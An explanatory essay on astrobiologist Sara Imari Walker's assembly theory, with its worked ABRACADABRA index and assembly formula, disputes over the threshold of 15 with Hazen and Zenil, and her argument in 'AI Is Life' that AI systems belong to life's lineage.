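# Sara Imari Walker on artificial intelligence, life and assembly theory

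## Sara Walker and how assembly theory measures an object's history

Sara Imari Walker is an astrobiologist and theoretical physicist at Arizona State University who studies how life began. This work has led her to two claims about artificial intelligence. She holds that AI systems are products of life, descended from the earliest cells through human language. She also thinks that the familiar story of a superhuman machine turning on humanity misdescribes what people are building. That story usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and ends in an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people come to control humanity's future. The systems she is discussing are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

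Both claims depend on an unusual view of what life is. Walker was applying ideas from her research on the origin of life when she wrote in *AI Is Life*, an essay for the magazine Noema, that a raven and ChatGPT are both products of several billion years of selection.

She came to that research partly by accident. In *Sara Walker on Life as No One Knows It*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, she recalls going to Dartmouth College to do cosmology and taking an astrobiology project only because her supervisor, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser, wanted to work on one. She planned to return to cosmology but never did. After her doctorate she moved to Arizona State to work with the physicist Paul Davies, who told her he didn't think anyone knew what the origin of life was and suggested she spend time working out what the problem is. They proposed that life begins when information starts to cause things.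 A sequence of DNA or a spoken sentence can rearrange matter far from it, and Walker found nothing in existing physics that accounts for this. She told Rutt that the idea was very hard to turn into a theory and that she spent much of her early career trying.

According to Arizona State University's profile, *Sara Walker*, she joined the university in 2013 and is now deputy director of its Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science. She is also on the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, which researches complex systems. She has published with Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, since 2016. They and their colleagues have developed assembly theory, which describes objects by how many steps it takes to build them and how many copies are found. Walker set out the theory for general readers in *Life as No One Knows It* (August 2024). According to American Scientist's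 review, *Some Assembly Required* (2024), the book's main thesis is that the current laws of physics can't explain life, and that life needs an explanation more than a definition, much as physicists have a theory of gravity and don't spend their time defining the word.

### Why definitions of life fail

A NASA working group developed a popular definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, Walker went through the definition word by word and said she thinks every word in it is wrong as a description of life.

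A strict reading of "self-sustaining" would exclude nearly every living thing. A virus cannot copy itself without the machinery of a cell, a parasite cannot live without a host, people depend on societies, and no organism survives without an environment. When Fridman brought up the fungus that infects an ant and steers its body, Walker said that the ant is effectively dead but something is still piloting it, and that the two together seem to be alive in some sense. A reading loose enough to include a tapeworm would do little to distinguish living things from nonliving ones.

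She objects to the word "chemical" because nobody has settled whether life must be chemical. She argues that life emerged in chemistry because chemistry is the first thing the universe builds that has more possible combinations than could ever exist, so some molecules get made and most never do. That reasoning doesn't restrict life to molecules, and she is willing to count language as life, though she told Fridman she was unsure whether to call it alive.

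In Darwin's sense, populations evolve as some variants become more common over generations and others die out. A single rabbit does not evolve, so read literally, the definition counts a population of rabbits as alive but not an individual rabbit.

A defender of the definition could reply that it refers to a "system", which can be a population. Walker more or less accepts this. When Fridman suggested treating a population as a living organism, she said that was fine too. She objects to people using the definition to test whether an individual thing is alive. The NASA wording may still be a good enough rule of thumb for planning a space mission, despite a few awkward cases. But those cases make it a poor basis for deciding whether something as unfamiliar as a language model is alive. Older criteria also have trouble with machines. Walker cites an essay by the astronomer Carl Sagan in which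 visiting aliens might take cars for the dominant form of life on Earth, because cars meet the textbook definitions.

Walker proposes looking at lineages instead of individuals. She told Fridman that life is "the process of how information structures matter over time and space". A lineage carries this process. It is a chain of objects and information in which earlier members make later ones possible, and an organism is a short stretch of it. In a passage from her book that she read aloud to Spencer Bailey in *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*, she writes that the first life never died but branched, and that its branches include trees, many minerals, her coffee cup and her keyboard. This account resolves the problem of viruses and parasites, since they come from the same long chain as their hosts, but its drawback is that it also includes the coffee cup.

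Walker defends the move with an analogy from the history of physics. Aristotle explained motion by the kind of stuff a thing was: solid things fall, airy things rise, and heavenly things go round. Much later, people with clocks and inclined planes found that they could drop these categories and describe all motion with a few quantities, such as mass, position and velocity. The moon falls by the same rule as a cup. Walker suggests that replication and metabolism may, like Aristotle's solidity and airiness, be conspicuous features that are not part of the general rule.

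The comparison with Newton is a good analogy for what a successful physics of life would look like, but it isn't evidence that one is possible. Newton could ignore the moon's colour because his equations predicted its position without it. A physics of life needs quantities that predict well enough to justify ignoring other details, and Walker and Cronin propose the assembly index and the copy number.

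### The assembly index

The idea came from the mass spectrometer, a laboratory instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. Cronin and Walker (2026) recount in *The Physics of Causation* that Cronin imagined running this process backwards and asked how few joins would put the fragments back together, if any fragment that appears twice needs to be made only once. That number is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when the builder can reuse anything already built.

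*Understanding Assembly Indices*, by Mathis, Patarroyo and Cronin, illustrates the count with the word ABRACADABRA, which has eleven letters of five kinds. Single letters are available from the start, so only joins count. Joining A to B, then adding R and then A, makes ABRA in three joins. Adding C, A and D takes three more and makes ABRACAD. The remaining letters spell ABRA, which has already been made, so one last join finishes the word, for a total of seven.

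A builder who reuses only AB needs nine joins, and one who reuses nothing needs ten, one for each letter after the first. No route takes fewer than seven, so the index is seven. A string's length is a poor guide to its index. A string of eleven As takes only five joins: making AA, doubling it to four letters, doubling that to eight, adding AA, and adding a final A. For the same reason, a big molecule with one repeating unit can have a lower index than a smaller, more varied molecule.

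For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and the calculation usually leaves out hydrogen atoms to keep it manageable. Diethyl phthalate, a small industrial chemical, has an index of 8. Taxol, a cancer drug first found in the bark of the Pacific yew, has an index of 23. Finding the shortest route gets rapidly harder as molecules grow, so for large ones a program may have to stop early and give an approximate value.

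The index gives a lower bound on the number of joins in an object's history, assuming the analyst has picked the right basic parts and the right kind of join. It does not recover what actually happened. No one made the word ABRACADABRA by gluing ABRA onto ABRACAD, and a yew tree does not make Taxol by the 23 joins on the shortest path. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, acknowledge this in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Nature, 2023). Because an object's full history is usually unknown, they use the minimum number of joins as a conservative stand-in.

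The assembly index resembles file compression, which stores a repeated piece only once. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* that the index adds nothing fundamental to existing compression-based measures.

### Copy number and the 2023 formula

An object with a high assembly index could still have formed by chance, so assembly theory also considers copy number, the number of identical copies of the object in a sample.

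Suppose a machine strings together eleven letters, each chosen at random from the five in ABRACADABRA. It can produce 5¹¹ different strings, or about 49 million. Most of them take at least as many joins as ABRACADABRA does, so a single intricate string needs no special explanation. But the chance that a second run repeats the first is about one in 49 million, and the chance that ten runs all give the same string is about one in 10⁶⁹. Anyone who found ten identical strings would conclude that the machine was not choosing letters at random, and that something in it stored the string or at least made it more likely.

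Sharma and colleagues make the same argument about objects in general. The number of possible objects grows faster than exponentially with each further join, so an unguided process spreads its material more and more thinly and very rarely repeats an object that takes many joins to build. They therefore take repeats of such objects as a sign of selection, by which they mean any process that leads some possible objects to exist and persist while others do not. Their examples include natural selection, human choice and, most often, an enzyme that steers a reaction towards one product out of thousands.

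The letter machine example makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the machine is equally likely to produce any string, while real chemistry strongly favors some molecules over others. Water molecules exist in enormous numbers, for example, and nobody takes that as evidence of life. Many copies of an object are therefore evidence of life only if the object is also hard to build, and experiments have to establish how hard. Cronin and Walker hold that molecules with an assembly index above about 15 are found only as products of life, but other researchers dispute this.

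Sharma and colleagues combine the two quantities in one equation. For a collection of objects, they define the assembly, *A*, as

$$A=\sum_{i} e^{a_i}\left(\frac{n_i-1}{N_T}\right)$$

The sum runs over every type of object in the collection. For type *i*, *aᵢ* is the assembly index and *nᵢ* is the copy number. *N_T* is the total number of objects, and *e* is the constant 2.718…. Dividing by the total lets a researcher compare a large sample with a small one. Subtracting one from the copy number means a type with a single example contributes nothing, however elaborate it is.

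A collection of 100 objects might contain ten copies of ABRACADABRA and 90 single letters A. The word has an index of 7, so its weight, *e*⁷, is about 1,097. A single letter needs no joins, so its index is 0 and its weight, *e*⁰, is 1.

$$A \approx 1097\times\frac{9}{100}+1\times\frac{89}{100}\approx 98.7+0.9=99.6$$

Swap nine of the ten words for letters, so that one ABRACADABRA sits among 99 As:

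$$A = 1097\times\frac{0}{100}+1\times\frac{98}{100}=0.98$$

The object with the highest index is the same in both collections, but the second gives weaker evidence that anything makes it reliably, and *A* falls by a factor of about a hundred.

This result depends heavily on the exponential, which Cronin and Walker derive in their 2026 paper. Every finished object implies a trail of earlier ones, which they want to count. They suppose that the count grows by a fraction 1/*P* at each small step, where *P* is the number of possibilities from which one is picked, and that *P* steps make up one join. After *a* joins, the count is (1 + 1/*P*)^(*aP*). This is the formula for compound interest, and it approaches *e*ᵃ as *P* grows without limit.

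Letting *P* go to infinity is a conjecture, though. It expresses their view that the future is an open continuum that selection divides into definite things. If *P* were 1, each join would double an object's weight, and ABRACADABRA would have a weight of 2⁷, or 128, instead of 1,097. A different base can also change which of two samples has the higher *A*. A chemist can measure the index and the copy number, but *A* is a way of weighting them. Any doubts about the conjecture therefore also apply to *A*.

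Cronin and Walker also changed the formula in the 2026 version. They replace *nᵢ* − 1 with *nᵢ*, count only the types that have more than one copy, and multiply the whole by a constant, Ω, which for molecules has units of energy per mole. Leaving Ω aside, the two collections above would score about 110.6 and 0.99. The change makes little difference in a case like this one, and an object with only one copy still adds nothing to the score.

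### Objects that are large in time

Walker likes to describe living things as very large "in time" rather than in space. An object's size in time depends on how much had to exist before it could, not on its age. A hydrogen atom may have existed for more than 13 billion years, but she would still call it small in time because almost nothing had to come before it. A person is large because an immense series of other things had to come first. She asked Fridman to imagine the entire history of the universe that led to him, and to think of that history as him. Walker treats time as something an object contains, whereas most of physics treats it as a backdrop through which objects move. She told Bailey that the assembly index measures, in some sense, how much of this "constructive time" there is.

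She illustrated the point with her colleague Michael Lachmann, a co-author of the Nature paper, who tells people who ask his age that he is 3.8 billion years old. He bases this on the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every cell. Cells have been rebuilding it continuously for about that long.

This description mixes up two different quantities. Lachmann's figure is in years and comes from geological and biological evidence of how long a lineage has lasted. The assembly index is a number of joins, so Taxol's index of 23 can't be converted into a date. Cronin and Walker do relate the two by setting clock time equal to the index multiplied by *P*, but they then take *P* to infinity, so the equation can't be used to calculate an object's age. "Large in time" is best read as a claim about how much had to exist before the object, and the index gives a minimum for that amount.

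On that reading, Walker thinks the largest known object is the technosphere, her name for life and technology on Earth as one integrated system. This claim goes well beyond what instruments can measure. Sharma and colleagues rely on measurements of molecules. They expect the theory to extend to human languages and computer programs, but say that for each new kind of object, someone must first work out which joins have a clear physical meaning. For a language model, that means deciding what the basic parts are (numbers in a file, lines of code, transistors, or sentences from the training text) before computing an assembly index.

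## Whether a high assembly index shows that life made something

Cronin and Walker begin their case for a threshold with the number of molecules that could exist but don't. Taxol, a cancer drug found in yew trees, has the formula C₄₇H₅₁NO₁₄, and the same atoms could form more than 10²³ different molecules. Taxol also has 11 places where its parts can take either of two mirror-image arrangements, so the same pattern of bonds has up to 2,048 versions. A yew makes the same version repeatedly because its enzymes steer each reaction. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), including Walker and Cronin, argue that a process without such steering would be very unlikely to make 10,000 identical copies, the number they treat as detectable.

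To estimate where chance gives out, they simulated three million branching trees of possible joins. The number of options at step *l* grew as *l*² in the most cautious version and as *l*³ in the most extreme. As a rough check, suppose that step *l* has exactly *l*² options, all equally likely. The odds against one particular route of 15 joins are then

$$1^2\times 2^2\times\dots\times 15^2=(15!)^2\approx 1.7\times 10^{24}$$

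to one. Real reactions run at very different speeds, so the simulation made some joins up to 10,000 times likelier than others and recorded only the likeliest route. It still put the chance of making a given molecule with an index between 15 and 20 at about one in 10²³. For comparison, 18 grams of water contain about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Taxol's odds came out between one in 10³⁵ and one in 10⁶⁰, though that assumes 30 steps, and the 23-join route would make them less extreme.

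These odds apply only to undirected chance, so the threshold also needs evidence from real samples.

### The 2021 experiment

Marshall's team estimated the index with tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks up molecules of one selected mass at a time. A varied molecule breaks into more kinds of pieces than a repetitive one. Each distinct weight among the pieces appears as a peak on a chart, so the number of peaks is a clue to the index. The team calibrated the method on more than 100 small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids) whose index they had already calculated. The number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the index, which was strong enough to estimate the index of a molecule with an unknown structure.

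They also calculated the index of about 2.5 million known molecules. Below about 250 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), the index mostly followed mass. They therefore focused on molecules between 300 and 500 daltons, broke up the molecules that gave the 15 strongest signals in each sample, and scored the sample by its highest estimated index.

The living samples included *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and Taxol. For comparison, the team tested extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite, as well as mixtures that origin-of-life chemists study, such as the products of the Miller–Urey spark experiment. Coal and burned yeast represented matter that came from living things but was no longer alive. The analysts tested some samples blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment, and biological material about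 30,000 and 14 million years old. The article describes its samples by type and gives no total.

Only material from living things scored above about 15, and the method detected biological molecules even in the 14-million-year-old sample. But some samples that life had made or altered scored lower, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky. Many of life's molecules are not that complex. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence* (2026) gives the amino acid tryptophan an index of 12, while ATP, which carries energy in cells, has 21. A low score therefore doesn't show whether life made a sample, while a high one is supposed to indicate life or its technology. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* counts many pharmaceuticals as "technosignatures" for this reason.

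The result fits the theory, but it covers only a small part of lifeless chemistry, and only the strongest signals within each sample. A single lifeless source of abundant high-index molecules would disprove the rule. The threshold has also gained little independent support since. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) restates it as an index above 15 in more than 10,000 copies, and cites the same kinds of samples.

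Robert Hazen, a mineralogist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, disputes the threshold. Hector Zenil, a computer scientist at King's College London, and his colleagues argue that the measurement mostly tracks a molecule's size. They also deny that the index is new or that it explains evolution.

### Complex clusters in minerals

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for complicated structures that form without life. Heteropolyanions are electrically charged clusters, mostly of metal and oxygen atoms, that form in water and can then become part of a crystal. Many have so much symmetry that they need few joins. One cluster in tourmaline has more than 100 bonds but takes only 11 joins, because it consists of three identical pieces. Other clusters take more:

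| Mineral containing the cluster | Index by the 2021 method | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Tourmaline (fluor-uvite) | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

The 2021 method counts the first bond as a step and can miss the shortest route, so it usually gives higher numbers than an exact calculation. Hazen's team suggests that a threshold of 15 by that method is probably 13 or 14 on the exact scale. Ewingite and ilmajokite exceed the threshold on either scale.

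In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues replied that the figure of 15 came from measurements of organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They expected the threshold to differ for other kinds of object. They also objected that Hazen's team had calculated the indices without measuring them, and that the clusters change form so readily in solution that nobody could count identical copies.

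Hazen's team answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024) that chemists do make such clusters in large numbers and study them in solution, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies. The bonds are also largely covalent. Oxygen from photosynthesis helped create the conditions for some of these minerals, but microbes did not build the clusters, and a lifeless planet could have similar conditions. The team had also used the Cronin group's calculator, with advice from Walker by email. They still accept much of the theory, since the clusters they examined all have assembly indices below about 25 and some of life's molecules have far higher ones.

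Hazen's clusters are a good reason to give up 15 as a universal threshold. They don't refute the narrower rule for organic molecules, but if each class of object has its own threshold, someone has to find it by measuring examples known to be lifeless. An instrument on another world may encounter chemistry for which nobody has done that. This work is incomplete even for minerals on Earth. *Quantifying the Complexity of Materials with Assembly Theory* (2025) reports assembly indices for about 4,300 crystal structures but leaves open whether minerals have a threshold at all.

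### Whether the index only measures size

Zenil's group reanalysed the 2021 data in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024). They compared each molecule's index with the length of its InChI, a standard text code for chemical structures, and found a correlation of 0.95. When they followed the 2021 procedure with code length in place of the index, they got a rule that lifeless systems make no molecules with codes longer than about 100 characters. They call that rule trivially false, and argue that the threshold of 15 is no better supported, because the original team never controlled for molecular length.

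They also report that compression measures sorted the samples into inorganic, dead and biological better than the index did, sometimes perfectly. This point is less serious than the one about length. The classification used only 30 items, and a flexible program can fit chance patterns in so small a set, so the perfect scores are weak evidence.

Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, a group that includes Walker and Cronin, reply in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (2025) that nearly all complexity measures rise with size. They argue that size alone is a poor sign of life because large repetitive polymers form easily without life. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (2026), Rutter, Sharma and colleagues compare three molecules that each score about 1,000 on an older complexity measure, the Bertz score. Benzo(j)fluoranthene,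 a compound of fused carbon rings found in meteorites, has an assembly index of only 6, while the other two have indices of 15 and 25.

So the index can separate molecules that an older measure treats alike. But across 99 million molecules in the PubChem database, the number of bonds explains about 72% of the variation in the index, on a logarithmic scale. A good test would use large, repetitive molecules from lifeless sources, which would count as signs of life by size but not by index. Rutter and colleagues instead show that replacing an index cutoff of 15 to 20 with a Bertz or similar score gives false positive rates of 17% to 32%. But they count a molecule as a false positive when it passes on the other score and fails on the index, so the comparison assumes that the index is right.

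Their main aim was to estimate the index from the data of simpler spectrometers, which fragment molecules only once and which many planned space missions will carry. They trained a machine-learning program to do this, and its error was a third of the best simple formula's. The program also tended to underestimate high indices, which makes a false claim of life less likely. In simulated data, though, the error nearly doubled when they trained the program at one collision energy and tested it at another.

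### Whether the index is just data compression

The objection that the assembly index isn't new rests on its resemblance to file compression. Ozelim and colleagues argue that the index is equivalent to Shannon entropy and to the family of compression methods that includes LZW. The Shannon entropy of a string depends on how often each symbol appears. LZW reads a file from left to right and builds a dictionary of the pieces it has found. As they tested longer strings, the ranking by LZW came to match the ranking by assembly index almost perfectly.

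Kempes and colleagues answer with two strings, *zbzbzc* and *zzzbbc*. Both contain three *z*s, two *b*s and one *c*, so a measure based on symbol counts gives them the same value. The first takes four joins because it reuses *zb*, and the second takes five. LZW also differs from the index on a string of one repeated letter. Doubling the string at every join produces 1,024 letters in 10 joins, while LZW needs about 45 dictionary steps.

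They also argue more generally that the index can't be the same thing as LZW or entropy unless all NP-complete problems turn out to have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. LZW and entropy are quick to calculate, but finding the exact index of a string is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems.

Kempes's group is right about that, but it doesn't make the index new. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) proves that a string's index equals the size of its smallest grammar, a quantity that computer scientists had already studied as a form of compression. A grammar here is a set of rules that rebuilds the string. For ABRACADABRA, one rule might be X = AB and the next Y = XR. Each rule makes one join, so the shortest route, which takes seven joins, gives the smallest set of rules. Ozelim and colleagues had also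 linked the index to grammars of this kind, and this part of their criticism is correct for strings.

Compression programs can also estimate the index well. Bieniawski (2026), in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, tested eight of them on 408 strings, including 20 proteins and 20 nucleic acid sequences. The best program overestimated the index by 4% on average for the most complex two-letter strings and was exactly right for the most complex four-letter strings. Bieniawski also found that string length accounts for part of the high correlations between such measures, which is a reason for caution about the near-perfect match with LZW.

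Kempes and colleagues say that the theory would not be invalidated if the assembly index were equivalent to some optimal form of compression, because the index is meant to describe how a physical object comes together. They imagine a polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short computer program can generate those digits, so in one sense the polymer is simple. But before life there were no computers to run the program, and the polymer would have to form piece by piece like any other chain of 100 units. This is a good reason to prefer counting joins to looking for the shortest program, but a weaker reason to prefer the assembly index to other measures of repetition, which don't need a prebiotic computer either.

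### Whether the index explains evolution

Ozelim and colleagues argue that no measure of an object in isolation can explain selection, because selection depends on how things interact with their surroundings, for example by competing for resources. They also point out that the index counts only exact repetition as reuse. Evolution also uses reversed and mirrored patterns, and nobody has shown that it prefers exact repetition.

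The reply from Kempes and colleagues depends on assembly theory's broad definition of selection, which includes even differences in reaction speed. Under that definition, many copies of a high-index molecule are good evidence that selection happened. But two enzymes can have the same index while one helps its host survive and the other does nothing, and the index doesn't explain why the first spreads. Assembly theory may help detect the results of selection, but I think this objection to the claim that it *explains* evolution is correct.

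*Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* (2026) adds that a complex molecule could be contamination, so its assembly index needs geological context before it counts as evidence of life.

### Texts, devices and language models

Outside chemistry, most of the calculations concern strings of symbols, such as Bieniawski's protein and nucleic acid sequences. In September 2025, Kempes and colleagues still listed language and "many types of technology" among the uses they expected to find for the theory.

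For a printed text, the basic parts could be letters, and the copy number could be the number of identical copies in circulation. For a phone, the parts might be transistors and screws, and the copies would be phones of the same model. Parts and copies are harder to define for a language model, but the obvious object to measure is its file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The basic parts would then be bits, and the copies would be identical files on different computers.

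A large language model has billions of weights, which makes its assembly index hard to calculate. Bieniawski's exact values stop at strings of 85 symbols, and some of them took a supercomputer. A compression program could supply an upper limit instead. But a file of random numbers has almost no repetition to compress, so it would score at least as high as a trained model of the same length. Copying both files to a thousand computers would give each a high value of *A*. That would correctly show that something was copying files, but it would not distinguish what the model learned from noise.

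The threshold of 15 doesn't work for phones, novels or language models either. Walker and colleagues hold that only objects of the same class are comparable, and a string of 20 different letters already takes 19 joins. Setting a new threshold would require examples known to have arisen without life, and there are none. People already know who made these things, so Walker's case for including AI in life has to rest on that history, not on a measured index.

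## The argument of the essay "AI Is Life"

Walker published *AI Is Life* in the spring of 2023, more than a year before her book. In it she makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI systems belong to the same history as every living thing. The second, much stronger claim is that AI may be the next major evolutionary transition, a change in which separate units combine into a larger one with new ways of storing and passing on information. Single cells did this when they formed bodies. Neither claim relies on a measurement, and she doesn't mention the assembly index in the essay.

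### How ChatGPT descends from the first cells

Walker starts from the premise that complicated objects such as cells, dogs and computers don't appear spontaneously. Making them takes information, which builds up through selection along a lineage. One of her examples is satellites, which people could launch only after Newton had worked out the laws of gravitation. Newton needed geometry and clocks, which depended on animals capable of abstract thought.

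She then argues that evolution stores information outside genomes as well as in them. Genes carry a record going back about 3.8 billion years, and a textbook on gravitation belongs to the same record because nobody would have written it if humans hadn't evolved. She concludes that human technology is part of the lineage that began with life. ChatGPT could not exist until human ancestors had diverged from other apes and developed language, just as ravens could not exist until dinosaurs, wings and feathers had evolved.

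An obvious objection is that software developers choose what to build, while nobody chose a raven's wings. Walker replies that human choice is also selection, only more directed and much more efficient, and that the people choosing are themselves products of evolution. That is fair, given how broadly she and Cronin define selection. But directed selection differs greatly from natural selection. An engineer can reject a design without building it, or borrow an idea from an unrelated machine, whereas natural selection works only on variants that exist, and ravens can't borrow a bat's wing. AI can therefore share our ancestry and still change in ways that are hard to predict from biology.

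Walker has since made a stronger version of the first premise. In a filmed talk for Antikythera, a think tank on technology, she asks the audience to imagine shaking a table covered in loose Lego. A few bricks might stick together, but nobody expects a model of Hogwarts castle. Standard physics gives the castle a tiny probability, but Walker says the probability is zero unless something with the right history builds it. No experiment could distinguish zero from a probability so small that trillions of lifetimes of the universe might pass before the castle formed. The essay doesn't need the stronger premise, because ChatGPT needs a history on either view.

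### The dead cat

Walker distinguishes "life" from being "alive". Life is every object that only evolution and selection can produce. Being alive means actively carrying out that process. A dead cat and a pencil are therefore both life, but neither is alive.

The essay's title classes AI systems as life but leaves open whether they are alive. A file of model weights on an unused hard drive seems to be life without being alive, like the dead cat. A model in daily use is harder to classify. Its output changes what people write and build, and developers consider its performance when they decide what to train next. But people still do most of the selecting, so the best candidate for being alive is the whole arrangement of people, companies and models. Walker leans toward this view, writing that humans are probably already "a few rungs down" in a hierarchy of systems that might count as alive.

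Her own objection to NASA's definition of life also applies to this distinction. She defines being alive in terms of evolution, but a single cat doesn't evolve, living or dead. She could answer that a living cat counts because it is a working part of a lineage that evolves, but then a chatbot with millions of users might count as a working part too. The distinction works well for cats and pencils, but I don't think it gives a clear answer for language models.

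Walker uses "alive" and "life" more loosely elsewhere. In the Antikythera talk, she says that objects past the complexity threshold can be called either "alive" or "life", and invites her listeners to choose. In a quotation collected on organism.earth, she suggests that societies may now be more alive than individuals, because societies sustain themselves. She told Bailey in 2025 that she and her colleagues consider a chain of objects making other objects to be more alive the deeper it gets. Taken literally, that could make the chain leading to a phone more alive than the one leading to a bacterium. The 2023 version is more useful because it at least distinguishes a living cat from a dead one.

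In the same interview, Walker said she doesn't mean the essay's title "in the way that people usually do". She doesn't think people are building human-like intelligences. She sees biology and technology as continuous because machines couldn't exist without humans, who couldn't exist without multicellular life, not because machines resemble us. On this reading, the first claim would still hold if AI thought nothing like a person, and it implies nothing about whether AI has feelings.

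### What the first claim adds

Walker defines life as whatever only evolution can produce, so including ChatGPT requires almost no further argument. She accepts that pencils count as life too. She also broadens "technology" to mean any application of knowledge that makes new things possible, and defines knowledge as information that selection has built up over time.

Wings count as technology on this definition, and so does translation, the process by which cells read DNA to make proteins. So do the two protein complexes that plants and other photosynthesisers use to capture light. These complexes helped fill the atmosphere with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago. The claim that "technology is life" is close to true by definition if life includes pencils and technology includes wings.

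A definition can still be worth adopting if it helps people find things out. Walker told Bailey that an iPhone found on Mars would be a biosignature, because nobody would think Martian geology had made it. That is a sensible rule for astrobiologists, who would learn that life had existed somewhere even though the phone itself wasn't alive. The definition also corrects a habit of discussing AI as if it had come from nowhere. But it doesn't distinguish ChatGPT from a pencil, so nobody can use it alone to predict what ChatGPT will do.

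The claim about ChatGPT also doesn't depend on the assembly threshold. Even if critics disproved the threshold, ChatGPT would still descend from human language. The threshold matters for the word "only" in Walker's definition. Cells make glycine, the simplest amino acid, but glycine also turns up in meteorites, so by her definition it isn't life, even inside a living cat. Lifeless chemistry can produce glycine but not a cat, and the threshold is meant to mark the point between them where it no longer suffices. Without the threshold, the boundary of life is vague, but AI is not a borderline case.

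### Whether AI is alive by other standards

In *A New Form Of Life*, a bolder essay published in Noema in September 2026, Haseltine (2026) says that AI is alive by any working definition drawn from biology. William Haseltine is a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies. He defines life as something that reproduces, produces variants, undergoes selection and takes energy from its surroundings, and he thinks AI systems do all four.

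Walker addresses the objection that AI depends on people for hardware and electricity. She answers that a virus depends on cells, and that humans depend on food and the Earth's atmosphere. A virus's genome does nothing by itself, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it.

This deals well with dependence but less well with reproduction. Unlike a viral genome, which contains instructions for making more viruses, a file of weights contains no comparable instructions, and engineers decide whether to copy it and what to train next. Human help doesn't rule out life, since farmers sow wheat, but a grain of wheat grows into a plant that makes more grain, and a language model doesn't grow into its successor. AI systems that copied and modified themselves without anyone's help would fit Haseltine's definition much better.

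Haseltine's conclusion resembles Walker's, but he looks for properties that a system has now. Walker rejects that kind of test and asks where the system came from. He therefore describes AI as a "second form of life", while she regards it as a continuation of the first. He also calls its emergence inevitable. Walker complained to Bailey about how often she hears that word, and said that assembly theory treats the future as open.

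The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) takes nearly the opposite view to Haseltine's. He calls what AI systems do "algorithmic mimicry" and thinks true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge in them. One of his central ideas is autopoiesis, the way an organism continually makes itself. A cell rebuilds the membranes and enzymes that keep it going, so its activity serves an end of its own. A language model doesn't build or repair the chips it runs on, and its developers choose what it is trained to do. Jaeger also contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where problems are not defined in advance, with the "small world" of an algorithm, where someone has already defined the problem.

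All of this is compatible with Walker's first claim, because a mimic built by organisms is a product of evolution, just as a pencil is. Walker also shares some of Jaeger's caution. She told Bailey that people can get confused by language models and credit them with properties they don't have. Jaeger's argument would count against her only if she had called ChatGPT alive or said that it has purposes of its own.

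### From light-sensing cells to a technosphere

Walker leads up to her second claim with a history of seeing. When life began, nothing could see. Some cells evolved receptors for light, and much later, animals evolved eyes, which in mammals rely on about 70 kinds of specialised cell. The mantis shrimp has up to 16 types of colour receptor, compared with three in humans. People then built microscopes and telescopes, and they now use algorithms to interpret the data. She compares this use of algorithms to the evolution of brains, which had to develop alongside eyes to process what the eyes took in.

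She sees a similar progression in how life is organised. Cells formed bodies, bodies formed societies, human societies developed language, and groups of societies now interact across the whole planet. "Thinking" technologies may come next, with the biosphere becoming a technosphere that unites life and technology. Her two examples of computation on a planetary scale are worldwide monitoring of the planet's health and large language models, which need text from all over the world for their training. She doesn't present this outcome as certain, noting that multicellular life wasn't inevitable even though it has evolved at least 25 separate times.

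The history of seeing doesn't establish the claim, because it shows only that later things depend on earlier ones. Telescopes depended on eyes just as image-reading algorithms depend on telescopes, yet the telescope isn't usually counted as a major transition. The argument needs some way to tell a transition from an ordinary invention.

Walker had helped to develop one possible test a year earlier. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, divide the history of an inhabited planet into four stages:

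| Stage | When on Earth | Relation between life, technology and the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Archean eon | Life has too few feedbacks with the planet to shape it strongly |
| Mature biosphere | After the Proterozoic eon | Life and the planet's chemistry strongly shape each other |
| Immature technosphere | Today | Technology pushes the planet into new states without regard for civilisation's health |
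| Mature technosphere | Possible future | Civilisation adjusts the feedbacks on purpose to keep the whole system stable and productive |

They use "technosphere" more narrowly than Walker does elsewhere, to mean the combined activity of technology on a planet. The last two stages differ in whether knowledge about the planet changes what its inhabitants do to it. Their example of an early step is the global response to the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. They call it only "nascent" planetary intelligence because individuals and governments still made the decisions. They mention that AI might help connect knowledge to action in the future.

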